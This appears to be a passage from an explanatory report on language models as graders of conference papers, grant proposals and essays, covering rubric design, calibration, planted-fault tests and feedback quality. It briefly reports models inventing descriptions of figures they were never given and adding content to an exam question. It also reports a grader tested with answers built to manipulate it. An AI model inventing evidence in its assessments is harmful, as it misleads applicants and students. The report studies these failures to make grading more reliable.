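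In another prompt, Qin and colleagues told the model that average ratings at large conferences are around 5.0 to 5.5. They instructed it to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. This nearly eliminated the average gap but produced the worst ranking of the ten. The uneven deductions may have introduced new errors or pushed many papers onto the same few scores. Because Qin and colleagues changed several instructions at once, they can't tell which one worsened the ranking.

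Telling a model what share of papers to accept doesn't reliably control how harshly it grades either. Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, and that roughly the top 30% should receive a favourable rating. Opus 5.5 still rated 12% of the papers favourably, and Opus 4.6 rated 92% favourably, even more than before. Each model saw one paper at a time, so it had to guess how that paper compared with the rest.

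### Tone when criteria are in place

Qin and colleagues' tone prompts bear directly on the case for rubric-anchored grading because they kept the same scored criteria and changed mainly the style of the review. The critical prompt included instructions to examine assumptions, methods and missing evidence sceptically, and that the critical style "must NOT mechanically downshift scores". The average rating was still 0.58 points lower than with the standard prompt, and the ranking was slightly worse.

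The critical prompt had a more serious effect on soundness scores, which rate a paper's technical rigour from 1 to 4. A sceptical reviewer ought to judge rigour especially well. The prompt moved the average score from 0.23 points too high to 0.08 too low and reduced the mean absolute error from 0.414 to 0.348, but it also lowered the rank correlation with the human scores from 0.348 to 0.229.

The constructive prompt asked the model to present weaknesses as opportunities for improvement. It hardly changed the overall ratings but lowered the rank correlation from 0.423 to 0.389. The quick-review prompt kept all the scores and shortened the comments, and the ranking got only slightly worse. Qin and colleagues tested these prompts on one model, so the size of each effect may differ on others. Still, the tone of the request affected the scores in this experiment, even though the prompts shared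 a form and scale.

### Why rescaling can't change the order

Researchers can correct a model's average and spread without changing the prompt. Qin and colleagues did this with a straight-line formula, where A is the model's score and A' the corrected score:

A' = aA + b

a = (standard deviation of human scores) / (standard deviation of model scores)

b = (average human score) − a × (average model score)

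Suppose a model's scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and human scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then a is 1.5 and b is −4.75, so scores of 6, 7 and 8 become 4.25, 5.75 and 7.25. The corrected scores have the human average and spread, but the papers stay in the same order, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number and adding the same constant never changes which of two scores is higher.

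The errors on individual papers can still be large. If σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is their ordinary correlation with the model's scores, the root mean squared error after this correction is:

σ × √(2(1 − r))

With r at 0.4, close to the rank correlations in the table, the error is 1.10σ. Always guessing the average gives an error of σ, so the corrected scores would do worse than that, and they do better only when r is above 0.5. A different correction, which multiplies a by r and pulls the scores towards the average, minimizes the error, which is then σ × √(1 − r²). With r at 0.4, that is 0.92σ, only 8% less than the error from guessing the average.

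Correcting scores the same way in every field also leaves errors that differ between fields. After Qin and colleagues rescaled the scores of four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all four still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than people did. They scored papers on the social effects and ethics of AI too high.

The gap between model and human scores was also related to features that no reviewing guideline mentions, such as title length. Among otherwise similar papers, the third with the longest titles had model scores 0.74 to 0.91 points higher, relative to human scores, than the third with the shortest. Long titles may have raised the models' scores or lowered the human ones, or title length may be related to something else about the papers that the researchers didn't measure.

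A small language model that Qin and colleagues trained on human ratings ranked papers better than any of the ten prompts did. Its rank correlation was 0.607 on papers it hadn't seen in training, and its mean absolute error was 0.790. So the text of the papers contains information about how people will rate them that DeepSeek's scores didn't capture. Some of that information may reflect reviewers' tastes rather than the quality of the work.

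### How far human scores can serve as the truth

A rank correlation of about 0.4 looks low, but human reviewers also disagree. In Qin and colleagues' data, two people's ratings of the same paper differed by 1.4 points on average. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the reliability of one reviewer's score at ICLR 2025 at 0.327, and that of the average of about four reviewers at 0.663. These figures imply two useful benchmarks for a model:

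highest possible correlation with the human average: √0.663 = 0.81

one reviewer's correlation with the average of four others: √(0.327 × 0.663) = 0.47

The variances for ICLR 2024 imply even less agreement, with benchmarks of about 0.71 for a perfect judge and 0.32 for a single human reviewer. DeepSeek's best rank correlation, 0.423, is therefore in the range expected of a single reviewer but well below what a perfect judge could reach.

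Guo compared models and people more directly by measuring how well each model and a third human reviewer agreed with the average of two other reviewers. Each model estimated a paper's percentile among all submissions. Claude Opus 5.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for the third reviewer on the same 99 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. All three differences could be due to chance, but the models don't appear to rank papers worse than one person does.

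A model that gives almost every paper the same rating may still be able to tell them apart on a finer scale. The twenty models gave one of the two middle scores, 2 or 3, in 473 of 475 reviews. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers whose outcomes were already known, Guo estimated how often a model would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a rejected one, counting ties as half. The estimate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra's ratings, no better than chance, and 72% for its percentiles.

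Human reviewers can also share biases. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that acceptance rates differed between topics even when papers had similar scores. A model that matched the human scores perfectly would reproduce any unfairness in them. A simulation in *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) also found that about 30% of the decisions at ICLR 2026 would change if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a rating by one level.

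Another problem with testing on old papers is that the models may remember the outcomes. Given only the titles of 60 papers with known decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 said it recognized 28, and it named the right first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. When Opus 4.6 reviewed papers with known decisions, it favoured all 11 that it said it recognized, but its verdicts on similar papers suggested it would favour only about five. Li and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both used papers from 2024 with public reviews, so memory could have made their models' scores look more accurate.

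### Are the stated faults real?

Researchers have often judged AI reviews by their scores or recommendations, which don't show whether the criticisms are sound. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists instead assessed each criticism that human and AI reviewers made of papers from *Nature* and related journals.

Planted errors are a simpler test, because researchers know where they are. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR 2026 papers and left evidence in each paper that contradicted them. In one type, the introduction claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still reported 2.25. The two open models that had rated nearly everything around 7 found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check numbers in the abstract against the results and descriptions of figures against the figures.

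This instruction was more useful than a general demand for severity because it specified what the models should compare. But they still missed 78% of the errors, and Alharbi doesn't report whether the instruction produced more unfounded criticisms. In half of the reviews based only on text, the models invented descriptions of figures they hadn't received.

Stronger models seem to invent fewer faults. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses that two versions of Claude Opus had listed in 30 papers. The text supported 87% of those from Opus 4.6 and 83% of those from the much harsher Opus 5.5. It contradicted 8% of those from Opus 4.6 and 5% of those from Opus 5.5, and the rest could not be settled from it. Opus 4.6 typically listed 12 weaknesses per paper and Opus 5.5 listed 27, so each made roughly one criticism per paper that the text contradicted. The checker was also a model, and it judged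 only whether each problem was present, not whether it was serious.

Software can check some criticisms of a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes Skepthical, a reviewer that runs code to test numerical criticisms, uses algebra software to test mathematical ones, and compares claims about other papers with the papers themselves. Judgements of novelty or importance are much harder to check this way.

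Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.6 differed in severity largely because of the faults they listed. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the two models' reviews and had both models rate the papers from the remaining text. The share of favourable ratings was 35 points lower with Opus 5.5's critiques than with Opus 4.6's. The gap was still 24 points after another model had rewritten the critiques in neutral language, so harsh wording explained only part of the gap.

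Almost every paper has real faults, so a longer list of them doesn't by itself justify rejection. On one paper that won an award at ICML, another machine-learning conference, four models identified the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section. Two of them gave the paper a 4, the highest rating, and the others gave it a 3 and a 2. A criterion for spotting such discrepancies would have helped little unless it also specified how much weight to give them.

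## How is a sound rubric written and tested?

A rubric for research grants can serve as an example. Its four criteria are real, but the project, the weights and the detailed wording are invented. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, has three or four experts score each application from 1 to 6, considering research excellence, national importance, the applicant's track record, and resources and management. The invented project would spend £420,000 over 24 months on cheap acoustic sensors that find leaks in rural water pipes.

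### From criteria to checkable statements

The funder should first collect its published criteria, the call for proposals, and past applications with their scores and reviews. The reviews matter because headings such as "research excellence" don't show what reviewers object to in practice. Thorne and colleagues asked four experienced reviewers to mark sections of real applications. The reviewers complained about unexplained acronyms, claims of novelty made without comparison to earlier work, and claims of urgency without evidence.

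Past marks can also reveal the weights people use. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) analysed 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. The data gave a total mark for each answer and a yes or no for each criterion, but not how many points each criterion was worth. The paper estimated those points by regression, and on three questions the estimates were very close to one or two points per criterion. The fit was poor on the fourth, partly because the markers had given 13 answers full marks without ticking any criterion. A funder that finds such a mismatch needs to work out what its reviewers reward before it writes its rubric. In the example, the four criteria have weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10.

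Next, the funder splits each criterion into statements that a grader can check. "National importance", for example, covers at least whether the problem is serious in the UK and whether anyone there would use the results. A proposal can do well on one and badly on the other, so each gets its own statement.

The levels should describe things a reader can point to. Rao and Callison-Burch contrast a response that "demonstrates excellent research" with one that cites at least three peer-reviewed sources. Two graders can easily agree on whether a response meets the second description, but an applicant could meet it with three irrelevant papers. The levels below therefore describe what the evidence is for as well as how much there is.

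The rubric must also list what the grader should ignore. In Thorne and colleagues' study, model reviewers raised detailed points about data protection and environmental sustainability that experienced reviewers considered too minor for a funding panel. A grader will probably keep raising such points unless the prompt excludes them.

Every deduction needs a quoted passage, but many faults are omissions, which leave nothing to quote. In those cases, the grader can quote the passage that comes closest to meeting the statement and explain what it lacks. The example also requires a passage to support full marks, because otherwise full marks would be the easier answer and the grader might become too lenient. A program can check that each quotation appears in the proposal, as Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) did in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* with the evidence their graders cited. This check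 catches invented quotations but doesn't show whether the grader understood the real ones.

### The prompt and a scored proposal

The full prompt follows.

> Assess the research proposal below against seven statements, using only the proposal and the text of the call. For each statement, choose level 2, 1 or 0, or "cannot tell".
>
> A. Advance on earlier work. 2: names an existing method and says how the project would improve on it. 1: does only one of these. 0: does neither.
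>
> B. Methods. 2: gives a method and a test of success for every objective. 1: gives both for at least one objective. 0: gives both for none.
>
> C. Need. 2: gives a figure for the size of the problem in the UK, with its source. 1: describes a UK problem without a sourced figure. 0: describes no UK problem.
>
> D. Users. 2: names an organisation and says how it would use the results. 1: names an organisation or a type of user, but no organisation with a specific use. 0: identifies no user.
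>
> E. Skills. 2: for every main task, names a person and relevant earlier work. 1: does this for at least one task. 0: does this for none.
>
> F. Costs. 2: links every cost above £10,000 to a task. 1: links some of them. 0: links none.
>
> G. Timetable. 2: puts the tasks in a workable order and finishes within the call's time limit. 1: does only one of these. 0: does neither.
>
> Do not lower a level because of writing style, length, an unfamiliar method, the applicant's institution, or missing information that no statement asks for. Do not penalise the same fault under two statements.
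>
> For every level, copy the most relevant passage word for word. If the level is below 2, say in one sentence what the passage lacks. If no passage is relevant, write "no passage" and list the sections you searched.
>
> If you hesitate between two levels, choose the one whose description fits the passage better. Choose "cannot tell" only if part of the application is missing or unreadable. If the application is complete but does not address a statement, choose 0.
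>
> Return the letter, level, passage and explanation for each statement. Do not calculate a total or recommend a decision.
>
> [Text of the call]
>
> [Proposal]

The prompt leaves out the weights because a program calculates the total. A language model can give a total that contradicts its own findings, as some of the exam graders did. Here is the result for the leak-detection proposal.

| Criterion and statement | Weight | Level | Passage and explanation | Points |
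|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research excellence: advance | 20 | 2 | "Current loggers miss leaks in plastic pipes. Ours will detect them below 50 Hz." | 20 |
| Research excellence: methods | 20 | 1 | "We will explore how operators respond to alerts." Gives no test of success for this objective. | 10 |
| National importance: need | 15 | 2 | "Rural mains lose 310 million litres a day (national leakage survey, 2025)." | 15 |
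| National importance: users | 15 | 1 | "Water companies will benefit from earlier warnings." Names no organisation. | 7.5 |
| Track record: skills | 20 | 2 | "Dr Osei designed our last two sensors, and Dr Lind wrote their detection software." | 20 |
| Resources: costs | 5 | Cannot tell | The cost annex is missing. | – |
| Resources: timetable | 5 | 2 | "Build, months 1–9; field trial, months 10–20; analysis, months 21–24." | 5 |

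The program leaves out any statement the grader couldn't assess:

total = 100 × (sum of weight × level / 2) / (sum of the weights assessed)

total = 100 × 77.5 / 95 = 81.6

Autorubric, open-source software by Rao and Callison-Burch, can also count an unassessable criterion as a failure or give it partial credit. Here, a zero for costs would make the total 77.5 and half credit would make it 80. If the funder's cut-off were 81, the outcome would depend on the rule for a missing annex, so it would be fairer to ask the applicant for the annex.

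A weighted total can also hide a decisive fault. A proposal with no usable methods and full marks for everything else would get 80. The additive checklists for conference papers had a similar weakness. A funder can guard against this problem by having a person review every proposal that gets a 0 for methods, whatever its total.

### Testing with work of known quality

The simplest test is to grade an application form that has headings but no answers, like Lin's empty answer sheet. It should get seven zeros. This checks that the grader doesn't use "cannot tell" for things the applicant left out. If it did, a proposal that contained only a good timetable would score 5 out of 5, or 100%.

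An empty answer can also show whether the grader gives credit for content that came from another document. When Deng and colleagues replaced pupils' answers with placeholders and attempts to manipulate the grader, it rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the failures, the answer was just a word such as "solution", and the grader filled in a correct justification from the reference answer. A grant grader might similarly credit an applicant with aims that appear only in the call for proposals.

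The next test uses good proposals that experts have already checked against all seven statements. Suppose the grader marks 20 of them and makes no false rejections. Its true rate of false rejection could still be about 14%. If the rate is p, the chance of 20 correct results in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

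Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 separate sound proposals with no false rejections, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Twenty runs on one proposal, or seven verdicts on each of three, would give much less information because their errors are likely to be related.

The funder can test whether the grader notices faults by planting one in a good proposal. In the leak-detection project, it could replace Dr Lind's record in detection software with unrelated work. The level for skills should fall from 2 to 1 and the total by about 10 points, while the other six levels stay the same. If the levels for methods and users also fall, the grader is letting one fault affect its judgment of unrelated criteria. A harmless change, such as plainer wording, should leave all seven levels unchanged. Repeating these tests with friendly and harsh requests shows whether the tone of a request affects the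 grades.

Thorne and colleagues ran the planted-fault test on six real applications to a UKRI council, with 42 kinds of fault. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was given the official reviewing guidelines and the text of the call, and reviewed each proposal either in a single pass or section by section. Three other models judged whether each review had criticised the planted fault. The table shows how often reviews clearly identified the fault.

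| Planted fault | Single pass | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | 35% | 53% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |

Official guidelines weren't enough for this model. It never flagged unexplained acronyms, perhaps because it could infer their meaning. The result for fit with the call may make the model look better than it is, since the researchers planted those faults in the call rather than the proposal.

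Reviewing by section also made the scores more repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.14 for the single pass. But the scores were about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale, and a severe reviewer will mention more faults of every kind. A detection should therefore count only if the review of the original proposal doesn't contain the same complaint.

### Setting the severity

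Graded examples can show a grader where people set the threshold, as they did in the bioinformatics course. On 819 yes-or-no decisions about the chemistry answers, five examples raised the accuracy of Rao and Callison-Burch's grader from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong.

A grader also learns from its examples how often to give each verdict. Autorubric chooses equal numbers of positive and negative examples to stop the grader from copying the pass rate. But if nine in ten proposals meet a statement, an even mix could make the grader too severe, so the funder should check false rejections again after adding examples.

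Another method is to tell the grader how scores are usually distributed. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tried 27 prompts with each of three models on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Some prompts included the usual distribution, for example that about 25% of essays receive a First, the top grade. Whether a prompt included the distribution accounted for 24% of the variation in error between prompts for Claude Opus 4.6, but it had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

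At one university, the best combination was Gemini with the full rubric, the distribution and a warning that models bunch their scores around the average. Its root mean squared error was 5.84 marks, compared with 6.95 for giving every essay the average mark. At another university, the same combination without the warning was the worst, with an error of 13.89, compared with 11.44 for the average. These were the extremes among many combinations tested on the same essays, so the gaps would probably be smaller on new essays. Even so, a funder can't assume that a prompt from another institution will work.

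Telling the grader what distribution of marks to expect also changes what a mark means. If the funder tells the grader that 20% of proposals usually succeed, an unusually strong group of proposals may get lower scores than the criteria justify. The assessment then becomes partly norm-referenced, even though the grader sees only one proposal at a time.

Scores can also be corrected after grading. Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, has a model answer a fixed checklist with cited evidence. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored works then converts the answers into scores with the same distribution as the human ones. With GPT-4o-mini on one set of school essays, weighted kappa was 0.708. It was 0.683 without the evidence step and 0.657 without the match to the human distribution, although these reductions were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Applying the same correction to scores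 from an ordinary prompt gave only 0.541, so the checklist seems to do more than change how severely the model grades. The correction can do harm if the next group of applicants is much stronger or weaker, because it maps their scores onto the old distribution.

Finally, the grader can leave doubtful cases to a person. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, three models scored each answer 20 times, and the researchers replaced uncertain scores with human ones. They chose the referral threshold using the first of five assignments and tested it on the other four. This was sensible because testing a threshold on the data used to choose it makes it look better than it is.

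For the grant rubric, the funder could refer a proposal to human reviewers if it receives a "cannot tell", its total is close to the cut-off, or repeated runs give it different levels. If the reviewers are more generous than the model, applicants whose proposals are referred will face an easier standard than everyone else. The reviewers will also never see errors the model repeats in every run. The funder should therefore also have them grade a random sample of the proposals that were not referred, without seeing the model's scores.

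### Rewriting and splitting the criteria

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a model could grade just as well from the funder's original text. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that the original text often works best. They compared five methods on four collections of expert-scored work: school essays, AI replies to harmful requests, AI answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

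The simplest method gave the grader the experts' rubric in a single prompt. In the second, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. The third checked the required items one at a time. In the fourth, a model split the criteria into weighted sub-criteria. The fifth used software to tune the prompt on graded examples that other models had written. The table gives GPT-4.1's mean absolute error as a share of the scale.

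| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Split by a model | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Tuned on synthetic examples | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The experts' rubric had the lowest error on three of the four collections and was almost level with the rewritten one on the essays. It had an advantage because the experts' scores defined the right answers, and most of those scores came from that rubric. A rewritten rubric may describe quality well but set a slightly different standard. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had exactly the same error after tuning, which suggests they had all started giving the same scores regardless of the work.

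Checking items one at a time may still help weaker models. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%, though the margins of error overlapped slightly. All five models are now old, and the study didn't test criteria that people had split by hand. But its results are a good reason to stay close to the funder's wording and to test the seven-statement rubric against the original text.

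Autorubric sends each criterion to the grader separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the others. Users can also measure the grader's agreement with people on each criterion, which can reveal problems that overall accuracy hides. On the chemistry answers, the grader was correct about 93.1% of the time on one criterion, but Cohen's kappa was zero. Nearly all the students had met that criterion, so a grader that marked it as met every time would have done equally well.

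The worst criterion gave a point for partly explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The grader agreed with people on only 15.6% of answers, and kappa was −0.385. Rao and Callison-Burch say the grader credited partial explanations that people had not. The rubric may have contributed, because a separate criterion gave two points for a full explanation. A grader that sees only the "partial" criterion could reasonably decide that a full explanation satisfies it. Another pair of "full" and "partial" criteria had a similar problem, with a kappa of 0.108 for the partial one. A single statement with three levels, as in the grant rubric, avoids this ambiguity.

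Autorubric's other safeguards had modest effects. Its default settings include graded examples and shuffled answer options. In a test on chatbot replies, these settings improved accuracy over a bare prompt by 3.1 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 with GPT-5.4-nano and 0.2 with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy varied much more between models, from 19.4% with Llama to 60.4% with Gemini.

### Revising the rubric from the grader's mistakes

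Once people have scored some of the work that the grader scored, the funder can count how often the grader confuses one level with another. Chu, Li and colleagues automated this process in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*. Their system finds the most common confusions, such as giving a 1 to answers that deserve a 0. For each confusion, it gives a model some of the errors, along with borderline answers that the grader scored correctly, and prompts it to write a new rule. It then keeps the rules that bring the grader's scores closest to the human scores on other answers.

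Chu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on answers from school pupils and teachers. With the experts' rubrics, average accuracy was 0.51 and kappa was 0.22. An earlier method that tried to fix all kinds of error at once raised these to 0.70 and 0.47, and the new system reached 0.78 and 0.56. In about 93% of cases, the best final prompt came from a rule aimed at one confusion rather than a combined set of rules.

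One question asked pupils how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer had four steps, from light reaching the pigeon to the falcon's brain processing the image. Pupils who gave one or two steps should have got a 2, but the grader gave 24 of them a 1 because their answers were incomplete. A new rule awarded a 2 for any correct step, which cut these errors to 4. But the grader then gave 9 answers a 2 when they deserved a 1. A second rule required an identifiable step in the light's journey and excluded vague statements about seeing. That reduced the new errors to 5 without bringing back the old ones.

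RAND's automatic tuning may have failed where Chu and colleagues' succeeded because RAND used synthetic examples. Chu and colleagues used real answers with human scores, roughly 140 to 300 for each question. Even so, the revisions could improve accuracy without improving judgement. On one physics criterion, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.90 but kappa was still about zero (−0.02), so the grader may only have learned to give the more common verdict.

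A funder can do the same by hand. If the grant grader often gives a 1 for users where reviewers gave a 2, the funder might find that the grader doesn't count local councils as organisations. Adding a sentence to the rubric would fix that. The funder should then check whether the grader now gives scores that are too high, using proposals that played no part in the revision.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

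A forum post, *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, proposes a quicker method. A model generates a dozen or two criteria, which stay the same for every work. It then scores each work from 1 to 10 on each criterion, ideally in separate requests, and averages the scores. The post argues that this average will vary less between runs than a single overall score, even if the criteria are somewhat arbitrary, but acknowledges that their quality affects accuracy.

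The argument about consistency is sound if the errors are independent. Suppose the score on each criterion varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of 16 criteria then has a standard deviation of:

1.5 / √16 ≈ 0.38

But averaging over criteria, like averaging over repeated runs, doesn't remove a shared error. If all 16 criteria reward polished writing, and this adds 2 points to each score for a fluent but empty proposal, the average will also be 2 points too high.

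More opinions don't always make scores more consistent either. Thorne and colleagues also had five versions of their reviewer assess each proposal, in roles such as cost analyst and methodological sceptic. The five then ranked each other's reviews, and a chair combined them. The intraclass correlation was 0.11, slightly lower than for one reviewer in a single pass, and the group detected no more faults. All five used the same model and the chair didn't simply average their scores, so this isn't a direct test of the forum proposal.

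A consistent grader can still be wrong often. In the two-category test by Deng and colleagues, about 16 of every 100 answers received the same wrong grade in all ten runs.

Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that consistency cannot establish validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. To test validity, the funder has to compare the scores with something outside the grader, such as independent expert judgements or faults it has deliberately added to a proposal. For example, if it deleted the methods from the fluent proposal, the score for research excellence should fall sharply. A grader with 16 criteria about style would barely change its score, no matter how many times it was run.

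## Does a rubric improve the written comments?

A grader can score an essay fairly and still write comments that are vague, wrong or useless. A good comment names a real fault that matters under the grading standard and that the writer can act on. Suppose an essay argues that students should have part-time jobs. "You never explain how a job helps with studying" is a good comment if the explanation is missing and the rubric rewards argument. "You misspelled 'restaurant'" may be true and easy to act on, but it may hardly matter. "The organisation is loose" doesn't tell the writer what to change, even if it's true and important.

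Most experiments measure only one or two of these properties. So far, there is some evidence that rubrics make comments more useful for revision, but much less that they make comments more accurate or help a model pick out the faults that matter.

### The rubric and the interface

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had 48 university students revise essays of about 200 words on part-time jobs or a smoking ban in restaurants. The essays initially scored about 60 out of 100. GPT-4.1 gave feedback in three forms, each to 16 students. One group got an overall score and a general comment. Another got a read-only rubric with four criteria (content, organisation, vocabulary and language use), descriptions of the levels and a score for each criterion, but no explanation of the scores. Both of these groups could ask for suggestions in a chat box. The third group got an interactive version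 of the same rubric, where they could click on a level to ask why the essay had or hadn't reached it, and the model could propose edits that would reach it.

GPT-4.1 then scored the revised essays, once with the rubric and once without it. The students rated the feedback from −3 to 3.

| Measure | Free text | Read-only rubric | Interactive rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gain, scored without the rubric | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
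| Score gain, scored with the rubric | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Correctness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The read-only rubric scored 3.1 or 7.6 points higher than free text, depending on the measure, which is roughly the effect of the rubric itself. The smaller figure may be fairer, because the larger one comes from scoring with the same rubric that students in the read-only group had been trying to satisfy. The interactive interface added another 7.5 or 7.0 points. By the researchers' strict significance threshold, the interactive rubric clearly beat free text on both measures, but the read-only rubric didn't.

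Even this comparison doesn't show whether a rubric improves comments, because the read-only group saw scores and level descriptions instead of a written comment. One student in the interactive group felt frustrated before trying the suggested edits because the rubric "did not exactly tell me what to improve on". In a second experiment, 36 people designed rubrics from scratch and received feedback on them in the same three forms. They rated the read-only form 1.1 on average for both helpfulness and correctness, compared with 1.7 for free text. Scores without explanations seem to have limited use, even when the criteria are explicit.

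The students in the writing experiment could question the rubric but not edit it. In a separate trial, six people edited their own rubrics, and writing scores rose by 10.5 points between the first and last versions. One of them noticed that the criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and decided to narrow it. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the editing helped.

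Bai and colleagues mainly measured whether writers could act on the feedback. Some of the gain came from edits the model wrote, but the students also revised one essay without help before the experiment and another afterwards. Their improvement from revising alone, as scored with the rubric, grew by 4.2 points in the free-text group, 6.3 in the read-only group and 9.7 in the interactive group. The students had apparently learned something they could use on their own, at least within the same hour.

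The correctness ratings record the students' own impressions, so they don't establish that the faults were real. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a model that, in its feedback on a statistics exam, added birds and fish to a question about owners of dogs and cats. A student would probably notice that, but might believe a fluent, mistaken explanation of a statistical concept. Students and teachers can also value different comments. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of more than 20,000 drafts by learners of English, teachers' ratings of individual comments had no significant overlap with students' reactions to them.

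### Giving the model the score as well

A teacher who has already marked the essays can give the model those scores along with the rubric. *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) compared three prompts for having GPT-5.1 write comments on school essays. One included the human scores and descriptions of the levels they represented, another included only the scores, and the third included the full rubric but no scores.

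Small models trained for the task then compared the comments on specificity, helpfulness and validity. A specific comment refers to particular parts of the essay, a helpful one gives advice the student can use, and a valid one fits the rubric's description of the level the human score represents. The table shows how often each prompt produced the best comments.

| Information in the prompt | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
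|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores and rubric | 56.7% | 40.7% | 63.7% |
| Human scores only | 2.2% | 9.5% | 27.3% |
| Rubric only | 41.1% | 49.8% | 9.0% |

The prompt with only the rubric did best on helpfulness. This may be because it was the only one that described the higher levels, and so what a better essay would need. Its poor result on validity is harder to interpret, because the test compares comments with the human score, which every other prompt included. The combined prompt also contained the descriptions that the test checks for, so a comment could do well by paraphrasing them.

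Helpfulness corresponds to advice the writer can act on, and validity comes closest to whether a fault matters under the standard. Specificity may look like a test of whether the fault is real, but it isn't one. To train the evaluator, Chu and colleagues calculated specificity from p, the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay, and q, the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to:

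specificity = 2pq / (p + q)

Suppose each of a comment's three sentences refers to a different sentence in a 20-sentence essay. Then p is 1, q is 0.15 and specificity is 0.26. A longer comment that referred to more sentences would score higher. The formula doesn't measure whether the criticism is right, so a comment that quotes a sound sentence and calls it faulty still counts as specific. Requiring a grader to quote evidence has the same limitation.

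Three English teachers compared pairs of comments, and the trained evaluators agreed with their choices 82% to 86% of the time. GPT-5.1 agreed with the teachers on helpfulness 61.5% of the time, not far above chance, even when it was given examples and told to reason step by step.

In a further test, GPT-5.1 wrote eight sets of comments for each essay using the scores and the rubric. The evaluators picked the best and worst sets, and a small language model revised the essay with each. The teachers preferred the revision based on the better comments in 70.3% of pairs. On a five-point scale, they gave those comments 4.67 for usefulness but 3.02 for agreement with the rubric. Comments that don't follow the rubric closely can therefore still help a writer improve an essay, though real students may respond to them differently from a small model.

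### Do the comments match the score?

If no teacher has marked the essay, the model has to choose a score and write comments that fit it. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models score and comment on more than 5,000 essays, with a rubric in the prompt. They used software to find mentions of each criterion in the comments and label them as praise or criticism.

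The comments generally matched the model's own score. On essays by university students learning English, criticism became rarer as the score rose and often nearly disappeared at the highest scores. On one set of school essays, the pattern was clear for content and organisation but irregular for word choice and conventions such as spelling. Some consistency is expected because the prompt asked each model to justify its score.

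But the scores agreed poorly with human ones. No model's weighted kappa exceeded 0.34, while two human raters reached 0.72 on the school essays. A comment can therefore match a wrong score. Mathew and colleagues read essays on which models and people disagreed strongly. The models had overrated short, undeveloped essays and marked down well-developed ones for small language errors. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the highest human score, most often in spelling. Criticism of such an error is accurate but gives it more weight than the human raters did.

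In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, three models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments on the weakest computer science answers, which teachers had scored 0 to 2 out of 10. The teachers included praise in 22.6% of their own comments on these answers. This is compatible with the essay results because Mathew and colleagues grouped essays by the model's score, while this study grouped answers by the teacher's. If a model overrates a weak answer, its praise can still be consistent with the score it gave.

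On those weakest answers, teachers pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, while the models did so in only 5% to 7%. The models offered suggestions much more often, in 60% to 77% of their comments compared with 3.3% of the teachers'. The researchers identified misconceptions and suggestions by searching for words such as "incorrect" and "should", so the figures are approximate and don't show whether the comments were right.

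### Which faults would a teacher mention?

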